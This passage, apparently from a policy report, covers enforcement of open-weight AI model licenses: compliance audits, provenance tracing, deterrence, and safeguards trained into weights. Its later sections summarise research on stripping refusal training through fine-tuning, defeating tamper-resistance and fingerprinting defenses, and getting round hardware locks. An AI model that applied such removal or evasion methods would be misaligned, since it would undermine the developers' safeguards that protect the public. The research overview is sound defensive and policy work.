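| Visible breach | Yes, after someone examines the product | Rarely | Usually, because hosts advertise their models |
| Solvent, identifiable defendant | Usually | Sometimes, as with an established data broker | Usually |
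| Achievable remedy | Publish the source | Stop the surveillance, though compliance is hard to check | Pay the fee or stop offering the model |

A surveillance ban therefore cannot be relied on to meet any of the four conditions, though a developer with solid evidence against an established company could meet the last two. Even with an injunction, the developer would have trouble detecting violations, because a data broker that promises to stop profiling people can continue on a private computer. GPL enforcers do not have this problem, since anyone can download the source code a router maker publishes and check that it works.

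## Whether model licenses are followed, and how breaches are found

Someone enforcing the GPL can buy a router and examine its software, but nobody can examine every computer that runs a downloaded model. Researchers can still check whether a model's license terms remain attached when other people build on it.

### What the audits measured

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the records of 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face. They searched Python code on the code-hosting site GitHub for the names of the roughly 9,100 models with more than 20 "likes". After discarding files that mentioned a model without running it, they had about 140,000 projects. They then scanned each project's license files and compared them with the license of the model it used.

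The licenses conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 pairings, or 35.5%. In about 97% of those conflicts, the model's license was restrictive and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Most of the models involved had machine-learning licenses, the audit's term for a category that includes Llama's license and the RAILs.

The 35.5% figure depends on a rule Jewitt and colleagues added, which requires any application using such a model to include the model's license terms. Under the European Union's compatibility table, designed for ordinary software, the conflict rate was only 3.2%. The stricter rule is closer to what Llama's license and the RAILs require of people who redistribute a model. But a GitHub project often contains only the model's name and code that downloads the weights from Hugging Face when run. A programmer who puts an MIT license on such a project may be licensing only their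 own code, so 35.5% probably overstates the share of real breaches.

Many of the conflicts also seem to result from carelessness. The researchers built a tool that suggests a compatible license, and it found one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, checked whether people follow permissive licenses, which make few demands. These licenses generally require anyone who redistributes the work to include the license text and the copyright notice. The audit traced datasets to the models trained on them, and those models to applications. Among items labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (a similar license), 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models lacked the full license text. Publishers had usually picked a license from Hugging Face's list without adding the license file. Large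 organizations did no better. Of 462 items from 15 prominent publishers, only 7 included both the license text and a copyright notice.

When a publisher leaves out its license text, it makes compliance harder for everyone else and weakens any later claim that a user saw and agreed to the terms, though it doesn't breach its own license. Even when a model came with complete documents, the application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%).

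The most recent of the three audits, *Don't Trust the Label* by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), covers 232,270 chains. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared license. In the rest, machine-learning licenses carried over in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. For example, 321 applications used StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, and declared a license, but 314 of them did not keep StarCoder's license category.

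Permissive licenses carried over from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but much of this may be coincidence rather than compliance. Programmers choose permissive licenses for most of their projects anyway, so an application can match its dataset's license even if nobody read it. The 5.75% figure for preserved notices is better evidence of how carefully people follow the terms.

The 2025 audit had put the survival rate of machine-learning licenses at the same step at just 0.4%. Neither paper explains the difference, but the samples and the counting differ in ways that could account for it:

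- **Sample.** The 2025 audit included popular models whether or not they declared their training data. The 2026 audit needed a declared dataset to start each chain, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare one.
- **Counting.** The 2025 audit counted links between models and projects. The 2026 audit counted whole chains, so an application using a model with ten declared datasets could count ten times. A few models with many datasets can therefore shift the result considerably.

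The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% is therefore not evidence that compliance improved tenfold, but both figures support the conclusion that use restrictions rarely appear in the license files of applications built on restricted models.

A missing label does not prove a forbidden use. Most of the 314 StarCoder applications may only help people write code, which BigCode allows, and an application that keeps the license could still be used to write malware. The audits measure whether later users are likely to learn of the restrictions, which affects whether a contract binds them, but they don't measure how those users behave.

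### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model on March 19, 2026, without saying it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed it and saw a model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and quickly did so again.

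The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. Both accounts could be true, but VentureBeat's includes the intercepted name, and congressional investigators later credited an independent developer too. A Cursor executive soon confirmed the connection, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

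Kimi K2.5 had a modified MIT license like the one Moonshot introduced with K2, which requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor was almost certainly above that threshold, since in November 2025 it had announced annualized revenue of more than $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. If that license applied to Cursor, its failure to display the name looked like a clear breach.

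Moonshot did not treat Cursor's use of its model as a breach. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The terms of that partnership are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they waived the display requirement or Moonshot chose to overlook a breach by a valuable customer. Cursor was embarrassed but apparently faced no legal penalty.

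Fynn was able to identify Kimi K2.5 from the traffic only because Cursor had mistakenly left the model's name unchanged on its servers. Cursor says about three quarters of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its own training, so the model performed differently from the original Kimi K2.5.

### Rakuten and DeepSeek's license

The Japanese internet company Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0 the same month, as part of a project promoted by Japan's economy ministry. It released the weights under Apache 2.0 and credited "the open-source community" without naming a base model. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that users found the label "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, which tells software how to load the weights. According to the technology site KOCPC, the number of layers and other settings also matched DeepSeek V3, which has the same total of 671 billion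 parameters (individual weights).

These matches are strong evidence, but not proof, that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. A developer can copy another model's architecture, the plan for how its parts fit together, and train new weights from scratch. Moonshot did roughly this with Kimi K2, whose architecture closely follows DeepSeek V3. Comparing Rakuten's weights directly with DeepSeek's would be more reliable, and anyone could do it because both companies published their weights.

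DeepSeek V3's MIT license allowed Rakuten to adapt, rename and sell the model. It required only that copies include DeepSeek's copyright notice and the license text. KOCPC reports that Rakuten deleted the MIT license and added a separate notice file, which would satisfy the license only if it contained both the copyright notice and the license text. If Rakuten omitted them, the breach resembled Katzer's use of the model-train software, and Rakuten could have fixed it by restoring one short file.

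### Llama and the Chinese military

Reuters reported on November 1, 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a paper that June, the researchers said they had tuned the tool for military dialogue and question answering, and that it could be used to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters did not establish whether the army had put it into service.

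Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and violated its acceptable-use policy. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little given how much China was spending on AI. Meta could do little more, because a US court order would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute. A few days later, Meta said it would make Llama available to US government agencies and contractors working on national security.

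Outsiders learned of this use because the researchers published it. Meta would not have known to object if someone had built a similar tool in secret. The researchers also named Llama, so nobody had to work out which model they had used.

### Tracing a model to its source

When a user hides a model's origin, the methods for tracing it depend on what the investigator can examine. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) note that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They consider such a model much harder to trace than telecoms equipment.

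Names like those in the Cursor and Rakuten cases are the easiest evidence to find, and training does not remove them. But anyone can change a name, and a configuration file may identify only the architecture. This kind of evidence has no meaningful error rate.

A tokenizer is harder to replace. It splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model reads, and different developers' tokenizers often split the same unusual word differently. An investigator can compare tokenizer files or send odd strings to a service that reports how many tokens it charged for. Developers normally keep the tokenizer when they fine-tune a model, because the model has learned to work with its tokens. A match suggests that one model was derived from another but doesn't prove it, because developers also reuse tokenizers for new models. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained its first OLMo models from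 scratch with a slightly modified tokenizer from an older model, GPT-NeoX. No general error rate exists for this method either.

#### Comparing weights and behavior

An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they learn from the same text. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a statistical test, which estimates how often two independently trained models would look as similar as the two in question. Across 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair, and it still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

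That test assumes nobody has rearranged the weights to hide their origin. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that can handle such changes and detect when a developer has reused only part of a model. It lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false alarms, though it performed reliably in their experiments.

A high similarity score can mislead readers who don't know how often unrelated models with similar designs score that high. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared a simple statistical pattern across the layers of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and accused Huawei of building on Qwen. Huawei denied it, and the correlation alone could not settle the dispute.

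Many companies keep their modified weights private, so an investigator can only send prompts and study the answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) checked whether a suspect model gave the same answers as a possible parent more often than unrelated models did. They tested over 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, much smaller than Kimi K2.5. The method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. An accusation based on it alone would therefore be wrong about 5–10% of the time, and more often if few of the models tested were derived.

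A developer that recorded the order of its training data can get stronger evidence. Models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model's recall follows the order in which the developer shuffled its training data. An unrelated model's recall should not follow that order. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of such a strong match by coincidence was around one in 100 million or less for all but six. The investigator must also be able to estimate the probability the suspect model assigns to particular passages, which a commercial service may not allow.

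#### Fingerprints and watermarks

Developers can also plant a fingerprint in a model before release by training it to give unusual answers to secret questions. If a suspect product gives the same answers, it probably contains the model. For example, if an unrelated model had a one in ten chance of giving each planted answer, its chance of matching five independent answers would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An investigator needs only ordinary access to the product to run this test.

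A developer needs many questions, because each one stops being useful once it is revealed, for example in court. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 fingerprints in a version of Llama 3.1 without making it noticeably less useful. The fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer that shares weights with only a few partners could plant different fingerprints in each copy and later work out who leaked a copy.

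Fingerprints are much less reliable against someone who expects a test and tries to avoid detection. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated all of them while keeping the models useful.

An output watermark marks the text a model produces. In one common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two groups, then slightly favors one group. A 200-word passage of ordinary text would contain about 100 favored words, typically varying by about 7. Fewer than one in a million such passages, by a wide margin, should contain 140 by chance. Short texts and heavy rewriting weaken the evidence.

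This works well for a hosted model because the developer controls the software that chooses the words. Someone who runs downloaded weights can use different software and produce unmarked text. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the weights, but *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the methods it tested was durable. Common changes such as fine-tuning, compressing a model or merging it with another could remove the mark.

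| Method | Access needed | After ordinary further training | Against deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover identifiers | Product files or network traffic | Remain | Weak |
| Tokenizer comparison | Tokenizer file or token counts | Usually works | Moderate, since replacing a tokenizer takes work |
| Weight similarity | Both weight files | Works well | Fairly strong with the newer test |
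| Behavioral comparison | Many answers, and sometimes training records | Usually works | Uncertain |
| Planted fingerprints | Ordinary use of the product | Good schemes work | Weak |
| Output watermarks | Enough text and the secret key | Often lost if trained into the weights | Weak for open-weight models |

### Knowing the model without knowing the use

These methods help most with commercial restrictions. If Moonshot can show that a cloud company is selling Kimi K3, then to prove a breach it needs only the company's revenue and the absence of an agreement. Proof that a data broker runs Llama would help Meta much less, because the broker may be using it to answer customer emails. Meta would still have to show that the broker used it to profile people without legally required consent.

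A watermark can come closer to revealing the use, because it connects a particular text to a model. It could show that a model wrote a fraudulent email, for instance, but not who sent it. It also cannot reveal a use whose output never leaves a private computer, such as an army's analysis of intelligence.

The House committees learned which models some companies ran and what they used them for, because Congress could request documents and briefings. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Airbnb assistant based on Qwen that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. The delivery company DoorDash disclosed that it made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with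 one, so those developers might have had no record of the use. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny read, the committees did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

A developer can demand similar documents in a lawsuit, but it usually first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible claim. The committees also recommend a standard for recording models' origins and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list could help an honest company notice a license it had missed, but it would not show what the company's customers do with the product.

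### When the threat of punishment deters

As noted earlier, a user who weighs gains against risks obeys only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In symbols, that is

*d* × *i* × *w* × *P* > *G*.

The table lists each part with invented values to show how the parts interact. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and the penalty is what the user would actually pay.

| | Large firm selling a model without the required agreement | Large firm using a model for forbidden surveillance | Anonymous user |
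|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (*d*) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Identification (*i*) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winning (*w*) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Penalty (*P*) | $30 million | $30 million | $20,000 |
| Expected penalty | $13.5 million | $540,000 | $10 |
| Gain (*G*) | $10 million | $2 million | $500 |
| Deterred? | Yes | No | No |

The firm that sells access to the model has to advertise, so the developer has a good chance of punishing it, even though the claim might fail in court. The surveillance firm has just as much money to lose but is hard to catch, so a penalty would have to exceed about $111 million to deter it. A court is unlikely to award that much for misuse of a free model. The penalty needed to deter the anonymous user would have to exceed $1 million, which most individuals could not pay.

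Better tracing barely changes the last two results. Suppose a fingerprint proves which model the surveillance firm used and raises the developer's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected penalty rises only to $810,000, because the developer still rarely learns of the surveillance. In the anonymous user's case, a fingerprint can show which model was used but not who ran it.

Publicity can deter a large firm more than a lawsuit would, since customers can leave without waiting for a judgment. If exposure would cost the surveillance firm $50 million in lost business, the expected loss from publicity is 0.05 × 0.90 × $50 million, or $2.25 million, which alone exceeds the $2 million gain. This may be why established companies often respect licenses that developers almost never enforce in court. Publicity doesn't deter an anonymous user with no reputation to lose, and it may do little to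 deter a surveillance company whose customers want what the license forbids.

The calculation also assumes that users know the rule and weigh the risk of breaking it. Many of the programmers in the license audits probably did neither, and a larger penalty would not affect someone who never noticed the license. Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub show developers the license terms of the models they build on and warn them of conflicts. Such warnings would probably prevent more careless breaches than the threat of a lawsuit.

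## Safeguards trained into the weights

A safeguard trained into a model's weights can stop a forbidden use without anyone having to detect a breach or identify the user. If a downloaded copy of Llama refuses to write malware, Meta doesn't need to know who asked. But the safeguard is part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

### Refusal training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and acquires most of its knowledge, including some the developer would prefer it lacked. In post-training, the developer teaches the model how to behave. The developer teaches it to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it when it declines. This training adjusts the weights until a refusal is the most likely reply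 to, for example, a request for help building a bomb.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds part of an acceptable-use policy into its behavior, but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only makes them usable. Someone who holds the weights can reverse a refusal the same way the developer created it, by training the model further and rewarding a different response. This takes little data or computing power because the knowledge is already in the weights.

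Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether its safeguards could be removed by training a version to comply with unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version's refusal rate fell to nearly zero and that it kept its scores on general benchmarks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also erode refusals by accident, as Tse and colleagues point out.

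The developer also acts only once, before release, while an attacker can study the finished weights and then decide how long to train (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026, *A Few Steps Further*). Researchers have tried to make up for this disadvantage in three main ways.

### Training against later tampering

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for the changes that someone might make after release. The best-known method, TAR, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

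1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a short time.
2. Measure how much of the harmful behavior comes back.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Correct for any loss of ordinary ability.

If θ stands for the weights the developer will release, the method looks for the θ that minimizes

*a* × *T*(attack(θ)) + *b* × *K*(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after simulated tampering, and *T* is a penalty, averaged over many simulated attacks, that grows as the harmful behavior returns. *K* is a penalty that grows as the released model loses useful abilities. The developer chooses *a* and *b* to balance the two penalties. Without *K*, the method could achieve perfect resistance by replacing the weights with random numbers.

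The choice of *T* mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's errors, the errors rose sharply during the first few simulated steps, but the attacker soon brought them back down. They restricted dangerous knowledge more successfully when they trained the tampered model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR, a training method meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Without a defense, the model answered 70.5% of questions on hazardous biology correctly, where guessing would score 25%. After the attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2% on these questions, compared with 64.9% for an earlier method. But TAR lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, even before any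 attack. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, since that budget would be enough to train a model without safeguards. This upper limit is reasonable, but TAR was tested only against attacks far below it. Most lasted about 500 training steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Zloczower and colleagues cite later work by Qi and colleagues, who found that changes as small as a different random seed could overturn the original conclusions about TAR.

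Other defenses let the harmful training succeed but try to make it ruin the model. One of them, CTRAP, simulates a harmful update and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary questions with a fixed error message. An attacker who trained the model to stop refusing would then also make it useless.

### Disrupting internal features

When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent the information the model has extracted from the text so far. Representation-based defenses are designed to scramble the activations that a harmful skill depends on.

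One such method is circuit breaking. For harmless prompts, the training keeps the model's activations close to those of the original model, so it works as before. For harmful prompts, it pushes the activations until they are at right angles to the original model's activations for the same prompt. The later layers then no longer receive the information they would have used to produce a harmful answer. A related method, RMU, instead pushes the activations for harmful material toward a random direction.

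These methods can suppress knowledge well in an unaltered model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that circuit breaking withstood some prompt-only attacks but quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to the suppressed subject. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could accidentally remove the safeguard. Tse and colleagues cite research suggesting that this happens because these techniques tend to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

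### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data instead of trying to suppress it later. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full dataset for some models and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

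The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from specialist biology papers. The second used a small language model to separate hazardous documents from harmless ones that used the same terms. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

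The researchers tested the models on biology questions that experts consider a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version that hid the options. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense and of subjects outside biology.

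The filtered models also resisted efforts to teach them the missing material. After O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, they were still substantially less knowledgeable than the unfiltered model. That is more than ten times as much tampering as the post-training defenses withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on them.

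Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. That limits the danger for simple questions, but it is less reassuring for a model that can search the web and combine many papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much missing knowledge hampers a large model in that kind of work.

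How developers filter training data seems to matter a lot. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology skills. Halving a dataset may leave enough examples for a model to learn from.

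Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th. Both methods became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. The filtered model scored near chance on medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although a model might be expected to need knowledge of a subject to recognize it.

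These experiments used small models, and neither study tested real weapons knowledge. On this evidence, filtering is still the most promising of the three approaches, because fine-tuning a filtered model has to add new knowledge instead of uncovering knowledge already in the weights.

### How the defenses hold up

Researchers who propose a defense usually choose the attacks used to test it. Casper and colleagues found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best post-training defenses fail after several hundred training steps when other teams test them.

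Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test to make such results comparable. They tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate removal of refusals. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully helpful). An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, at least one attack raised its score for harmful answers above 0.74.

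TAR reduced the worst score for its Llama model by 0.12, but it also weakened the model's general abilities. Even before tampering, the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none reliably resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Larger size didn't help either. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 under one kind of tampering, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

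Some defenses did better against a much weaker attack that used little training and few harmful examples. A method called Booster lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. Such a defense might protect a business whose training data accidentally contains a little harmful material. *TamperBench* tested refusals rather than missing knowledge, so its results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

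Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They surveyed 15 defenses and tested six of them on four models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. The model became more harmful in every run, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale from 0 to 1. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528.

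One defense, VAA, kept the harmfulness score of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But Zephyr with VAA started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 without a defense. CTRAP, which is meant to ruin a model when someone tampers with it, mostly failed on Zephyr. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to all 15 defenses being designed to resist a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes or trains for a short time. Further training changes the model more than the defenses were designed to withstand. The researchers' own attack was limited too, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not survive a longer one.

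### What removal costs

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much effort it takes to break a safeguard than whether it is unbreakable.

Even the best result is modest when measured only by the computing power an attack uses. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which comes to about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the real obstacle. The dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has yet measured how good the material has to be, and obtaining it would be much less of a barrier in a subject with good public textbooks.

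The cost to the attacker also depends on the alternatives. Someone who wants a harmful answer can

- remove the safeguard, at cost *R*;
- download a copy from which someone else has removed it, at cost *D*; or
- use a different model, at cost *A*, which includes any loss of quality.

A sensible attacker will pay only min(*R*, *D*, *A*), the lowest of the costs of removing the safeguard (*R*), using a copy someone else has altered (*D*), and using another model (*A*). If removal costs $50,000 but a rival open-weight model would serve the same purpose for $2,000, the safeguard costs the attacker at most $2,000, and doubling the removal cost would add nothing. Once a skilled team publishes an altered copy, *D* may be little more than the price of running the model. A high removal cost therefore delays the first altered copy more than it hinders the people who download it later.

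OpenAI used a comparison of this kind when it decided whether to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the result with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, an existing model performed at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they concluded that releasing it would add little risk. They had not given the rival models the same extra training, so the scores may understate how close those models were.

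This reasoning is sound for a single release but weaker for a series. Each new model becomes an alternative that the next developer can cite, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A strong safeguard is most valuable on a model that is clearly ahead of any other model people can download, because then *A* is high. It also protects the public for longer if other leading developers adopt similar safeguards.

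Whether the effort of removing a safeguard is enough to deter misuse depends on the user. A curious hobbyist may give up after a refusal. A fraudster will look for a copy of the model with the safeguards already removed, and an intelligence agency has the resources to remove almost any safeguard researchers have tested so far.

### Restrictions that depend on the user

Even an unbreakable safeguard could enforce only some of the rules in a license, because a model responds only to the text or images it receives. If an army and a charity send it the same request to plan the delivery of 40 tons of food, it has no basis for helping one and refusing the other. Training it to refuse such requests, or filtering out knowledge of logistics, would deny help to both. The model could ask who the user is, but the army could lie.

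The table applies this to restrictions from Llama's and Moonshot's licenses and similar ones.

| Restriction | What makes a use forbidden | Can training enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons | Mostly the subject of the answer | Partly, through refusals and missing knowledge |
| No malware | The code and what the user does with it | Partly, but security testers need similar code |
| No profiling without consent | Whether the people profiled agreed | Hardly, since the records look the same either way |
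| No military use | Who the user is and why they ask | Only for specifically military subjects, such as weapon design |
| No use by EU companies | Where the company is based | No |
| Separate agreement above a revenue limit | The company's accounts | No |

Filtering training data works best when a harmful use requires specialized knowledge that few harmless uses need. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole scientific fields has produced durable safeguards, while filtering out simple tendencies such as rudeness has not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen but no particular facts to be abusive. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Even when the subject is well defined, filtering can make a model less useful to legitimate users, as a hospital would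 have no use for Rathi and Radford's model, which lacks medical knowledge.

A developer can train a model to refuse requests that mention a forbidden purpose, such as choosing targets for an air strike. That would stop careless users and make the rule clear to honest ones. But a military user could avoid a refusal by leaving out the purpose or dividing the work into ordinary tasks, such as identifying vehicles in photographs. To enforce a rule about who may use a model, a developer needs a control outside the trained behavior, such as a customer account or weights encrypted to run only on approved chips.

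## Locks in firmware and chips

A robot maker can write a rule into a machine's firmware and use digital signatures to keep the owner from changing it, as phone and game console makers have done for years. The maker signs every piece of software it releases with a secret number called a private key. The device uses a matching public key to check that a file came from the maker and has not changed since. The public key can't create signatures, so an owner who reads it off the device still can't sign a modified program.

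### How a device enforces a rule

A well-locked device combines six elements:

1. A fixed key. The factory records the maker's public key, or a short fingerprint of it, in microscopic fuses inside the main chip. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the owner can't substitute another key.
2. Secure boot. When the device starts, it first runs a small program built into the chip. That program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, which checks the piece after that, and so on. If a file fails the check, startup stops.
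3. Signed updates. The device installs new firmware only if the maker signed it.
4. Rollback protection. Old firmware also has a valid signature, even if it contains a known flaw. A counter that can only go up therefore records the oldest version the device will accept.
5. Attestation. The chip has a private key of its own. It takes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the result together with a random number from whoever requested the report. The random number stops the owner from sending an old report again.
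6. A renewable license. This is a signed file that names the device, the functions it may perform and an expiry date. The device fetches a new one online, or the owner enters a signed code by hand.

In a hypothetical example, the maker of a delivery robot forbids mounting weapons on it. The robot's accessory port supplies power only to equipment with a certificate signed by the maker. The robot's license lasts 90 days. The owner bolts on a paintball gun, plugs it into the port and presses "fire" on a tablet. The control software finds no certificate, leaves the port off and records the attempt.

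The owner then edits the control software to skip the check. The edited file no longer matches its signature, so the robot doesn't start. Next the owner tries last year's firmware, which the maker did sign and which has a flaw that would let the gun through. The robot rejects it because it is version 5 and the counter has been at 7 since the latest update. Taking the robot offline keeps out new restrictions, but the license expires within 90 days and the legs stop working. Before renewing the license, the maker can demand an attestation report and the record of refused commands.

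Finally, the owner gives the gun its own battery and a radio trigger. The maker wanted to ban guns, but its lock could only control a power socket, so the robot carries the gun as ordinary cargo and passes every check.

### Shipping weights encrypted

Someone who has a plain copy of a model's weights can run it with any software. A developer can instead ship the weights encrypted and release the key only to a protected area of a processor, a technique called confidential computing. For a bank that wants a model on its own servers, it could work like this:

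1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the bank the file.
2. The bank's server starts a protected area, whose memory other programs on the machine can't read.
3. The processor sends the developer an attestation report showing that the chip is genuine and which software is running in that area.
4. If the software is the approved version, with its filters in place, the developer sends the key in a form that only the protected area can decrypt.
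5. The model runs inside the protected area, and only its answers come out.

The developer regains some of the control it would have as the model's host. It can require particular safeguards and refuse to send the key the next time the server starts, while the bank's prompts can stay private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this controlled deployment and suggests that it could make powerful models available in countries the developer trusts less. Controlled deployment can't help with Llama, because people already have unencrypted copies.

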